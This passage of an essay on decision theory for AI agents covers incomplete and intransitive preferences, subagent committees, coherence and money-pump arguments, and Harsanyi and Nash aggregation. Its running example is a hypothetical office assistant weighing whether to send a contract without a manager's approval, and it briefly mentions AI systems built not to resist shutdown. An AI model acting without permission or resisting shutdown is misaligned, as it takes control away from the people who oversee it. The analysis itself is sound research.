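A single criterion can also produce a genuine cycle. Suppose lottery A pays £2, £4 or £9, lottery B pays £1, £6 or £8, and lottery C pays £3, £5 or £7, with each lottery's three prizes equally likely. A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while someone who goes by the average prize will be indifferent, because every average is £5. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle, looked for cycles in people's choices, and considered whether noisy but transitive preferences could explain them. They concluded that people's preferences can be predictably intransitive.

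Later evidence on romantic partners counts against May's finding. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and the researchers compared four transitive models of their choices with four that allowed intransitivity. Overall, every transitive model explained the data better. The two results are compatible if cycles appear mainly when an experimenter makes the criteria conflict evenly. So a developer who finds no cycles in the assistant's ordinary work can't conclude that the assistant has only one criterion.

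### A committee that must agree

Suppose the assistant changed couriers only when the new one was at least as good on price, speed and reliability. It would keep whichever of A, B and C it already had, because switching to either of the others would make something worse, so nobody could charge it for switching in a circle. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on when such preferences need more than one utility function, starts from this kind of agent.

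In his example, an agent prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It will not trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function over the four pizzas describes them. Some numbers do respect the preferences it has, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. But these would suggest a hidden preference for mushroom over pepperoni, and swapping the two middle numbers would fit just as well.

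Wentworth instead describes the agent as a committee of two members. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, and both must approve any change. Their scores, with the pepperoni member's first, are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. They accept a trade from cheese to pepperoni because neither loses. The pepperoni member blocks a trade from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse.

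A committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. Formally, this is the fewest scores each option needs so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores higher on all of them, with ties allowed as in the pizza example. A complete ranking has dimension 1, and the pizza example has dimension 2. If we add anchovies as a third topping, which the agent always wants but will never trade for the others, there are eight possible pizzas and the committee needs three members. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

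Order dimension does not count unranked options. If the office assistant's finishing and permission shards formed a unanimous committee, their bids from the earlier example would give these scores:

| | Finishing | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Ask | 6 | 8 |
| Stop | 0 | 9 |
| 50 per cent chance of rushing, otherwise stopping | 5 | 4.5 |
| 80 per cent chance of rushing, otherwise stopping | 8 | 1.8 |

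The committee needs only two members, even though it cannot rank any two of the three basic options. It prefers asking to the 50 per cent gamble, because asking scores higher for both members. It has no preference between asking and the 80 per cent gamble, because the gamble scores higher than asking for the finishing member and lower for the permission member. The assistant changed its choice on this gamble earlier, when the finishing shard's activation rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

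*Why Subagents?* does not deal with gambles, and calls the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved part of it. Robert Aumann began work on expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), replaced the single utility function with a set of them. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They proved that such a set exists, and is essentially unique, whenever the preferences meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory other than completeness, for a broad class of prize spaces that includes every finite list of prizes. The result applies to lotteries with given probabilities, so it does not settle what happens when the parts hold different beliefs or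 the agent's preferences depend on its past.

This gives the developer a way to measure the two goals separately, provided the assistant really requires both to agree. The developer starts with a gamble between rushing and stopping, and offers to replace it with asking. If *p* is the chance of rushing, the gamble scores 10*p* for finishing and 9(1 − *p*) for permission. Asking scores at least as well on both goals when 10*p* is at most 6 and 9(1 − *p*) is at most 8, so the assistant accepts the replacement when *p* is between 1/9 and 3/5. The upper limit shows that asking is three-fifths of the way from stopping to rushing on the finishing scale. The lower limit shows that it is eight-ninths of the way from rushing to stopping on the permission scale. The holiday lottery measured the traveller's single scale in the same way.

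### When the route matters

An agent's preferences can also depend on how it reached its current situation. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Someone who recorded only the cities would see a reversal. He solves this by splitting New York into two states, "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia". Once the record includes the route, the preferences may be consistent. The traveller cannot move directly from one version of New York to the other, so no choice would reveal a preference between them.

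He calls the missing information *hidden state*, meaning something internal that the agent's past choices have changed and that affects its later ones. His main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is how wealth is distributed among the traders. Suppose a market has two traders with £100 between them. One keeps 80 per cent of her wealth in shares and the other keeps 20 per cent. If the first has £60 and the second £40, together they hold £56 of shares. If past trades have instead left the first with £40 and the second with £60, they hold £44 of shares, even though prices and total wealth could be the same.

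Even if each trader in the example has an ordinary utility function, the market as a whole need not have one. *Why Subagents?* connects this to what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. One reader later searched the economics literature and found no general proof of the version of the claim Wentworth needs, only a paper showing that a market's utility function could not take a certain restricted form. The two-trader example still shows how the mechanism works.

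The office assistant may also have hidden state. It might send a contract at once after a morning of urgent requests, but ask about the same contract after a morning of legal queries. The assistant would look inconsistent in a log that contained only the final request, but if the log also included the morning's conversation, the developer might find a stable pattern for each kind of morning.

Hidden state can also explain away an apparent cycle. An agent might pay to switch couriers until it is back with the first one, notice this, and refuse to continue. Its full state has changed even though its booking is the same, because it now remembers the first trip round. The developer should therefore offer the same cycle several times, since an assistant that loses £3 every day has a more serious problem than one that loses it once.

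### From a committee to separate parts

Because human choices seem to depend heavily on their history, Wentworth suggests that in most situations people behave roughly like a committee of utility maximisers. He also bets that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single one.

The second step does not follow from the first, since the theorem shows only that a committee *could* have produced the choices. A simple program with no members or negotiations could make all the pizza agent's choices by following one rule, never to accept a pizza that lacks any topping on its current one. Similarly, a clerk's choices may fit a committee perfectly when he keeps the current supplier only because he hasn't had time to compare the alternatives. One commenter on a later discussion made this point about ignorance and limited computation, and another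 replied that such agents can still be modelled as committees. That is true, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's objection to treating facts about committees as facts about everything that a committee can model.

Another commenter had worked through several examples, and the rule of unanimous agreement alone seemed to explain the results. Wentworth largely agreed. He added that some systems behave like unanimous committees without looking like them. In a market, for example, each trader can refuse any deal that affects her own holdings. From this idea he predicted that a subagent within a person can usually veto decisions about the thing it cares about, which he thought fitted how people respond when asked to trade one sacred value against another.

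The pattern in the office assistant's choices depends on the rule for combining its considerations. If its two shards add their bids, the only sign of two motives will be a ranking that changes between contexts, as it did earlier. If each shard has a veto instead, the ranking will have gaps even when the context stays the same. With three criteria and a majority rule, the ranking may form a cycle. A developer who sees one of these patterns has learned something about how considerations combine in the assistant, but less about how many mechanisms it contains.

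Wentworth argues that we can still infer mechanism from behaviour. He suggests that evolution can explore different arrangements of subagents without producing one that wastes resources by going in circles, whereas small changes to most other designs would produce waste. Committee-like behaviour would then usually come from real committees. But the couriers are a counterexample to the general claim that arrangements of subagents avoid going in circles, because three sensible criteria combined by majority rule do go in circles. The argument works only if evolution preserves the veto as well as the subagents, which no experiment has shown. It also assumes that the subagents cannot do better by making deals with one another, which Wentworth later doubted.

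The committee model also can't predict every choice an agent makes when it starts with nothing. Suppose the agent has no pizza and must choose between pepperoni and mushroom. The unanimity rule covers only when to give up something the agent already has, and Wentworth accepts that the choice here depends on internal details that the preferences leave out. An office assistant often faces a new request with no arrangement already in place, and the preferences do not determine which starting point is right. The committee will favour stopping if the developer treats "do nothing" as the starting point, and rushing if the developer treats the request itself as an instruction to send.

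### What counts as an outcome

An observer can see several parts in choices that a single mechanism could produce, but can also fit a single utility function to any choices at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any observed history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows how to construct a utility function that fits any behaviour. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is a possible next action, *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if *a* is what the agent would do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, it maximises *U*. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches.

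May's experiment shows how this makes a utility function uninformative. A student who chooses between each pair of three partners can produce eight patterns of choices. A utility function over the three partners, with no ties, fits six of them and rules out the two cycles. But if "x, having turned down y" and "x, having turned down z" count as different outcomes, there are six outcomes instead of three. A function that assigns 1 to each outcome the student chose and 0 to each one she turned down can then fit any of the eight patterns. Even the 17 students whose choices were circular count as perfect utility maximisers, because no pattern is ruled out.

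Like a utility function, a committee of subagents can be made to fit nearly anything an agent does, including cycles and gaps in its preferences, if the theorist may choose any number of members and any voting rule. Either description is informative only if someone fixes the outcomes in advance and, for a committee, the voting rule as well.

Shah notes that utility functions defined on snapshots of the world, with no history, cannot capture everything we care about. For example, a contract the office assistant sends with the manager's permission and one it sends without can look identical in the supplier's inbox. They differ only in what happened before, which is the firm's whole complaint. So the developer has to count some history as part of the outcome, such as whether the manager agreed, and exclude the rest, such as whether the deadline came in the first line of the request. If the developer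 lists what counts before reading the log, the claim that no single utility function fits the assistant's choices can turn out to be false. But some function will always fit if the developer can add to the list whenever a choice is hard to explain.

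## Testing whether coherence arguments require a single utility function

Coherence arguments, which have been influential in AI safety, imply that a gap in an agent's ranking of options must leave it worse off in some way. The assistant that declined to switch between procedures A and B has such a gap, though its refusal wasn't obviously foolish. If the arguments are right, an assistant with two unranked goals has a defect even when no part of it is working against another.

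### The claim in its strong form

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes the strong claim that any agent we cannot view as maximising expected utility is using a dominated strategy. He allows that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but expects that a powerful AI would still look coherent to people who could not spot its mistakes.

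One of his examples is a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives his budget saves. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and refuses the machine, he could have saved two more people and kept $900,000. Once no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, his choices fit a consistent price for a life, such as $500,000, even if he never thinks of one. (Options too large for the remaining budget complicate this slightly.)

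Similar reasoning applies to someone who wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however much she values an orange.

For gambles, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, an experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss added beforehand, which leaves the person with nothing half the time. In his version, a switch selects the prize and starts on the $1 million. Before the toss, someone with both preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, they face the first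 choice and pay another penny to move it back, which leaves them two pennies poorer with the switch in its original position.

As with May's students, whether preferences are incoherent depends on what counts as an outcome. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences over three cities wastes money on taxis. But AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that people often pay an airline to take them away and bring them home, and do not feel cheated, because they wanted the trip as well as the destination.

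Even with the outcomes fixed, the examples don't cover every agent without a utility function. Alice and the person at the switch lose because they make trades they strictly prefer at the time. An agent that doesn't rank some options against each other has no such preference between them to exploit. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

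### A money pump that forces nobody

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, as happened to the stamp collector. Ruth Chang suggested one for agents with incomplete preferences. Under procedure A, the office assistant sends renewals within an hour without approval, and under B it sends them the next day with approval. A− is the same as A but takes seventy minutes. The assistant prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either.

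The agent starts with A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. Someone then offers to swap B for A−, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It now has A−, although it could have kept A. If it decided each offer by a coin toss, this would happen one time in four.

The assistant's preferences permit these two swaps but don't require them, whereas the stamp collector's required every swap. The assistant could avoid the loss by always keeping the procedure in force, as it did in the small-improvement test. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, proposes a more flexible rule: the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the assistant would refuse to swap B for A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A−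 to B.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X. If the agent could not foresee this, the loss may be due to its ignorance rather than a flaw in its preferences.

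Thornley also examined the theorems cited for the strong claim and concluded that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies, and it assumes completeness. *Dutch book* arguments show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they restrict only the agent's beliefs. One defender of Yudkowsky's essay fairly objected that it never relied on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The essay relies on Wald's theorem, which shows that undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. But Wald's theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent without complete preferences must acquire them.

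### Two diners with vetoes

An agent that avoids sure losses can still miss sure gains. John Wentworth originally held that the committees in *Why Subagents?* lost nothing by having gaps in their preferences, but Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, persuaded him otherwise. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an informal version of the argument.

In their example, John and David share a pizza. They receive three offers, each of a randomly chosen topping in place of whatever they have, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are:

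| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they can turn down the anchovy and take the pepperoni. But if they start with anchovy, they can't switch to pepperoni, and if they start with mushroom and are offered only anchovy, they keep the mushroom.

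Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether John and David both gain depends on how often each change would happen. Suppose John's waiver would move 20 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, David's would move 40 points from anchovy to pepperoni, and the two effects add. If both always waive, mushroom loses 20 points, anchovy loses 20 and pepperoni gains 40. John's expected utility rises by 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. David's changes by 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0, so he has no reason to sign.

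Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John always waives his veto, but a coin toss decides whether David waives his. On average, David's waiver then moves 20 points from anchovy to pepperoni, which cancels out the anchovy that John's waiver adds. Overall, 20 points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Since each diner values pepperoni 1 unit above mushroom, each gains 0.2 units.

The same method works whenever preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Here, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and does not rank anchovy against either. The office assistant's preferences over A, A− and B follow the same pattern, so the small-improvement test also tests for strong incompleteness.

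In general, the contract adds a preference for the third option over the worse one with probability *p*, and a preference for the better option over the third with probability *q*. The frequency of the third option rises continuously with *p* and falls continuously with *q*. If setting both to 1 would make the third option more frequent than before, the agent keeps *q* at 1 and lowers *p* until the frequency returns to its original level. If it would make the third option less frequent, the agent keeps *p* at 1 and lowers *q* instead, as John and David did. Either way, the only net change is that the agent ends up with the better option more often and the worse one less often.

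An agent without strong incompleteness has nothing to gain from such a contract, but Wentworth and Lorell show that it already has a utility function. If it has no preference between X and Z, and none between Z and Y, then it has none between X and Y, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. Its options therefore fall into groups, with no preference between options in the same group. For any two groups, it prefers every option in one to every option in the other. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

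This treats a lack of preference as equal utility, so a utility function can now describe the earlier pizza agent that would not trade pepperoni for mushroom. The agent lacked a preference only between those two, so we can assign 0 to cheese, 1 to pepperoni, 1 to mushroom and 2 to both toppings. But if there were also a slightly better pepperoni pizza, and the agent still wouldn't trade mushroom for it, its preferences would be strongly incomplete and those numbers would no longer describe them.

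John and David's coin toss also shows the difference. If David gives up his veto, they have a complete ranking. If he keeps it, the only remaining gap is between anchovy and pepperoni, so one utility function still fits. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent always has a reason to make them more complete. However, the resulting utility function only ranks a finite list of states. For the agent to maximise expected utility, its choices between gambles would have to meet further conditions, so the contract alone doesn't establish Yudkowsky's full claim.

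### What the contract needs

John and David may not agree on the terms. If David waives his veto with probability *q* and John always waives his, John gains 0.8*q* − 0.2 and David gains 0.4 − 0.4*q*.

| Chance that David waives his veto | John's expected gain | David's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both gain at any probability between 1/4 and 1, but John wants it as high as possible and David wants it as low as possible. Keeping the amount of anchovy constant gives a probability of 1/2, but neither has to accept that as fair. If each holds out for better terms, they may not sign anything. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the pair could end up with dominated preferences if bargaining breaks down.

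They also need similar beliefs about the offers. Suppose David thinks anchovy offers will be rare, so that John's waiver would move only 5 points instead of 20. David would then expect to lose 0.1 under the coin-toss contract. He would expect to gain only if *q* is below 1/4, but John gains only if it is above 1/4, so no contract in which John always waives suits both. Letting John waive only some of the time doesn't help, because the limit on *q* then falls in the same proportion for both of them. Different beliefs do make other deals possible, such as bets or insurance, but Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether these would make the argument work.

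The contract must also be enforceable. The coin toss takes place as soon as they sign. If the contract lets David keep his veto, John can expect to lose 0.2 by keeping his promise, so he would like to back out. If it requires David to waive his veto, David can expect no gain from the arrangement as a whole, but he would gain 0.4 if he broke his promise while John kept his. Two people can ask a court to enforce their contract, but it is less obvious what would enforce one between two parts of a neural network.

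Another problem is that John and David think only about the next pizza when they trade, but sign the contract for the sake of later ones. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia, but think it makes sense in some realistic cases. For instance, a designer, evolution or a training algorithm might shape an agent's preferences in advance, and the agent might then act on them one step at a time.

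If the members also looked ahead while trading, they would sometimes want a topping because they could trade it for another. A mushroom pizza would be valuable if many vegetarians nearby were offering sausage in exchange for mushroom. But its value would fall as the time for trading ran out, or if John and David learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. A fixed ranking of toppings would no longer be enough, so the contract would need to be a policy that takes into account the time left and what they had learned.

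Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes a real market. If the market behaves like a committee with vetoes, then traders are missing gains, and someone could in principle earn a fee by arranging the contracts. Wentworth and Lorell ask economists why nobody has become rich this way. One possible answer is that the conditions above are hard to meet because real traders disagree about the future, bargain badly and break agreements.

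### Planning without a contract

An agent might also collect the missing gains by planning ahead. Suppose the office assistant now works under A−. The firm will let it change to B today and from B to A tomorrow, but not directly from A− to A. An assistant that switches only to a procedure it prefers to the current one will refuse B and stay with A−. An assistant that compares whole plans can consider three, which end in A−, B and A. It can reject the plan that ends in A− because A is better. It may then pick either of the others without having to rank A against B.

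Sami Petersen develops this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never require it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences allow but don't require it to do so. An agent that meets both conditions is *invulnerable*. The assistant that always keeps the current procedure avoids the pump but is not opportunistic.

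Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent can pick any plan that is acceptable at the time of choosing, unless another such plan strictly dominated it earlier. In the money pump, this rules out the plan that ends in A−, even after the assistant has moved to B, so the rule has the same result there as Thornley's. Petersen proves that an agent using the rule is invulnerable, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

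The proofs assume that there are finitely many plans and that the agent has precise probabilities. They also assume that its preferences are stable and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, although the preferences need not be fully transitive. If the agent simply makes a new plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition would fail if, for example, the manager could predict the assistant's later choice and acted on the prediction. An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them does not need this condition.

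Another worry is *trammelling*, where repeated choices gradually remove an agent's freedom to choose between unranked options until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this does not happen to agents that know what choices they might face, because they start with several acceptable plans and picking one doesn't make the others unacceptable. He describes this part of his case as conceptual, not as a formal result.

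Unexpected offers are a different case. Suppose the assistant trades A for B, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A−. An extended version of the rule forbids taking A−, because A was available and better. The assistant has to keep B, so its history in effect determines its choice between two options that it doesn't rank against each other.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then at least one option from each class stays open, however many choices the agent faces. For the assistant, the classes might be procedures with approval and procedures without. It would learn to take the fastest procedure within each class, but it would remain free to choose between those two. Petersen's result does not cover John and David's toppings, because sausage is comparable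 with both mushroom and anchovy, which are not comparable with each other.

### Who has a reason to commit?

Wentworth was not convinced, because on his reading Petersen's agent settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. All the trammelling still happens, but at the first moment. Petersen had already discussed a similar worry, using the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay.

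The small-improvement test can help decide between these descriptions. If the assistant picks B from A, A− and B, we could describe it as indifferent between A and B. An indifferent assistant would always choose B+, a slightly faster version of B, over A, but an assistant with a gap in its ranking might not.

They also disagreed about whose interests a contract serves. Wentworth thought that if the members of a committee would agree to trades that make its preferences more complete, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit itself to acting the same way, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen answered that a group of subagents differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer to what it would do anyway under his rule, and his theorem implies that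 none exists. Another participant replied that this is not reassuring, because Petersen's agent may have nothing left to gain only because it is already making the trades that the members would have made.

John and David's numbers help show how much of this disagreement is real. If the pair were one agent that accepted only immediate improvements, it would have a reason to change, because the coin-toss contract replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which the agent prefers even under its original, incomplete preferences. But an agent that already plans ahead could adopt a policy with the same effect, without a contract. Petersen accordingly traces the opposing argument to the assumption that the agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its default only for something it prefers. The argument gives such an agent a reason to stop choosing this way, but gives an agent that plans ahead much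 less reason to complete its preferences.

In a related exchange with Thornley, Wentworth suspected that Thornley's counterexamples worked only because they used small decision trees, in which most trades could never happen, and that the problem would matter less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen later replied that his results hold for trees of any size, as long as some tree faithfully represents the agent's situation.

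Wentworth's concern about later behaviour is still partly justified. If David's gains count double, every contract in the table above gives the same total of 0.6, so an observer could describe the pair as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. John Harsanyi's theorem on combining preferences also gives a weighted sum. The pair had no such weights before they chose, but someone who saw only their later trades could not know this. The difference between having no weights beforehand and seeming to have them afterwards matters for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that do not resist shutdown, because Wentworth cares about what such a system does after it has picked a plan.

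### How strong the pressure is

Capable AI systems may still have gaps, even if gaps can leave an agent worse off. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers the argument that developers, competition and AI-assisted research will all make systems more capable, and that capable systems will not be open to exploitation. He thinks the argument has some force but doubts it shows that these systems will be fully immune.

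His evidence includes institutions that survive fierce competition, such as company boards. Boards often decide by majority vote, which can give the board cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. They may keep voting this way because nobody exploits the cycles, or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. A money pump is a danger only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to. An agent with coherent preferences can still be harmed by fraud, threats or a better-informed investor.

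The effort developers spend on removing cycles or gaps from a system's preferences could instead go into improving its reasoning about finance, which might protect it from more common losses. Maximising expected utility over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable, so real systems can at best approximate it. Bales therefore makes the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation pushes systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet or in which someone is likely to exploit them.

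Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict a system's behaviour, though he does not develop the argument. He finds no such pump for continuity, which rules out refusing a risk no matter how small it is. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, which may be excessive but isn't a guaranteed loss.

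Much of Bales's case for doubt concerns losses to an adversary, but he grants that events can also lead an agent into a bad sequence of choices without one. John and David miss their gains although nobody is trying to cheat them. The office assistant could likewise stay with A− for months because the only route to A passes through B. Pressure to remove this waste may be more common than pressure to resist money pumps, because ordinary training rewards better results whether or not anyone is exploiting the system. AI Impacts adds that the arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices could thwart. A fixed reflex that sends receipts would not be under this pressure.

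So the lack of a single utility function is not in itself a fault in the office assistant. A developer who finds a gap in its preferences should check whether the assistant often ends up with a result that both of its goals rate below another it could have reached. If it does, the developer could improve its results by having it plan further ahead. Training might also strengthen the habit of accepting B on the way to A without the developer intending it, if the reward depended on a month's results instead of single requests. Parts that could bargain might also agree to adopt that habit.

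## Combining conflicting goals

A part can cheat only if there is an arrangement to break, so before a developer says that the office assistant's finishing part cheated, it helps to know what deal the finishing and permission parts could both have accepted as fair. Such a deal is one possible *benchmark*, or standard for judging defection. Other benchmarks are the designer's goal and the goal of the whole agent. Finding a fair deal requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns the goals of several parts into one choice. Economists have proposed many such rules, and they disagree even on simple problems such as how to share a cake.

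### Why rankings are not enough

The simplest rules use only each part's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no such rule can turn every set of complete, transitive rankings into one complete, transitive ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if every part ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must do so too. Second, the combined order of two options must depend only on how the parts order those two. Third, no single part's ranking may always prevail.

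Arrow's proof, written with voters in mind, applies equally well to rankings based on one person's criteria. The three couriers from earlier rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on reliability. Majority rule meets Arrow's three added conditions but produces a cycle. Awarding 2 points for first place on each criterion and 1 for second avoids the cycle and gives every courier 3 points. But if C becomes the slowest, A rises to 4 points while B stays at 3, so A now beats B although neither has changed. Ranking the couriers on price alone avoids both problems, but then speed and reliability never count.

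Arrow's theorem constrains a single agent less than it constrains a country. A voting system has to handle any rankings the voters submit, but an assistant needs a rule only for the criteria it has. The assistant may also know how much the options differ, for example that one courier is £1 cheaper but a day slower, while rankings give only the order. Rules that use the strength of each preference can therefore make trade-offs that rules based only on rankings cannot.

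### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, measured strength of preference with gambles, as the holiday lottery did. His theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences between gambles satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory. So do the preferences of the group. And if every individual considers one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group; if someone also strictly prefers it, the group does too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. (The 1955 version had a weaker third premise, covering only indifference, which left open whether the weights were positive.)

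*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics and also applies to the office assistant. Suppose the finishing part cares only about when the contract goes out, and scores it from 0 (never) to 1 (at once). The permission part cares only about approval, and scores it from 0 (none) to 1 (written approval). The whole agent scores the worst outcome for both parts as 0 and the best for both as 1. It scores sending the contract at once without approval as 0.4, and getting written approval for a contract that never goes out as 0.6.

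What is it worth to send the contract in the evening, which the finishing part scores at 0.8, with verbal approval, which the permission part scores at 0.5? Compare two coin tosses:

- In one, heads brings evening dispatch with verbal approval, and tails brings neither.
- In the other, heads brings evening dispatch without approval, and tails brings verbal approval but no dispatch.

With either toss, the finishing part has a 50% chance of evening dispatch and the permission part has a 50% chance of verbal approval. Both parts are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the whole agent must be indifferent too.

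The finishing part values evening dispatch as much as an 80 per cent chance of immediate dispatch. The permission part is indifferent between them, so evening dispatch without approval is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the whole agent. By the same reasoning, verbal approval without dispatch is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The second toss is worth the average of these, 0.31. The first toss is worth half the value we are looking for, because tails is worth 0. The two tosses are equally good, so that value is 0.62, which is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, a weighted sum of the two parts' scores.

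The proof assumes that any outcome for one part can occur with any outcome for the other. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, and other proofs do not need it.

The theorem does not supply the weights. In the earlier example, the assistant's finishing part scored rushing at 10, asking at 6 and stopping at 0, while the other part scored them at 0, 8 and 9. With equal weights the totals are 10, 14 and 9, so the assistant asks. Multiplying the finishing part's scores by five doesn't change its preferences, but the totals become 50, 38 and 9, so the assistant rushes. Someone has to decide how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts the theorem's premises must at least act as if such comparisons made sense.

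The second premise matters most for an agent with conflicting motivations. It assumes that the whole agent has complete preferences that fit expected utility theory, and it is unclear whether the office assistant does. So the theorem shows what form a single utility function takes if the agent has one and respects what its parts agree on, but it can't show that an agent with several goals has one.

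### The sum and the product

Suppose two parts of an agent share a cake. If the first gets a fraction *x*, its payoff is *x* and the second's is 1.1(1 − *x*). The payoffs add up to 1.1 − 0.1*x*, which is highest when *x* is 0. A rule that maximises this equally weighted sum therefore gives the second part the entire cake, because it gets 10 per cent more from each slice.

In 1950, John Nash proposed a different rule, which is to choose the option with the highest product of the parts' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing without an agreement, the product is 1.1*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 1/2.

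| Rule | First part's share | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0 | 0 and 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest product | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Equal payoffs | about 0.524 | 0.524 and 0.524 | 1.048 |

*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's rule is a compromise between equality and the sum that leans towards the sum. In the cake example, though, maximizing the product gives a result very close to equality.

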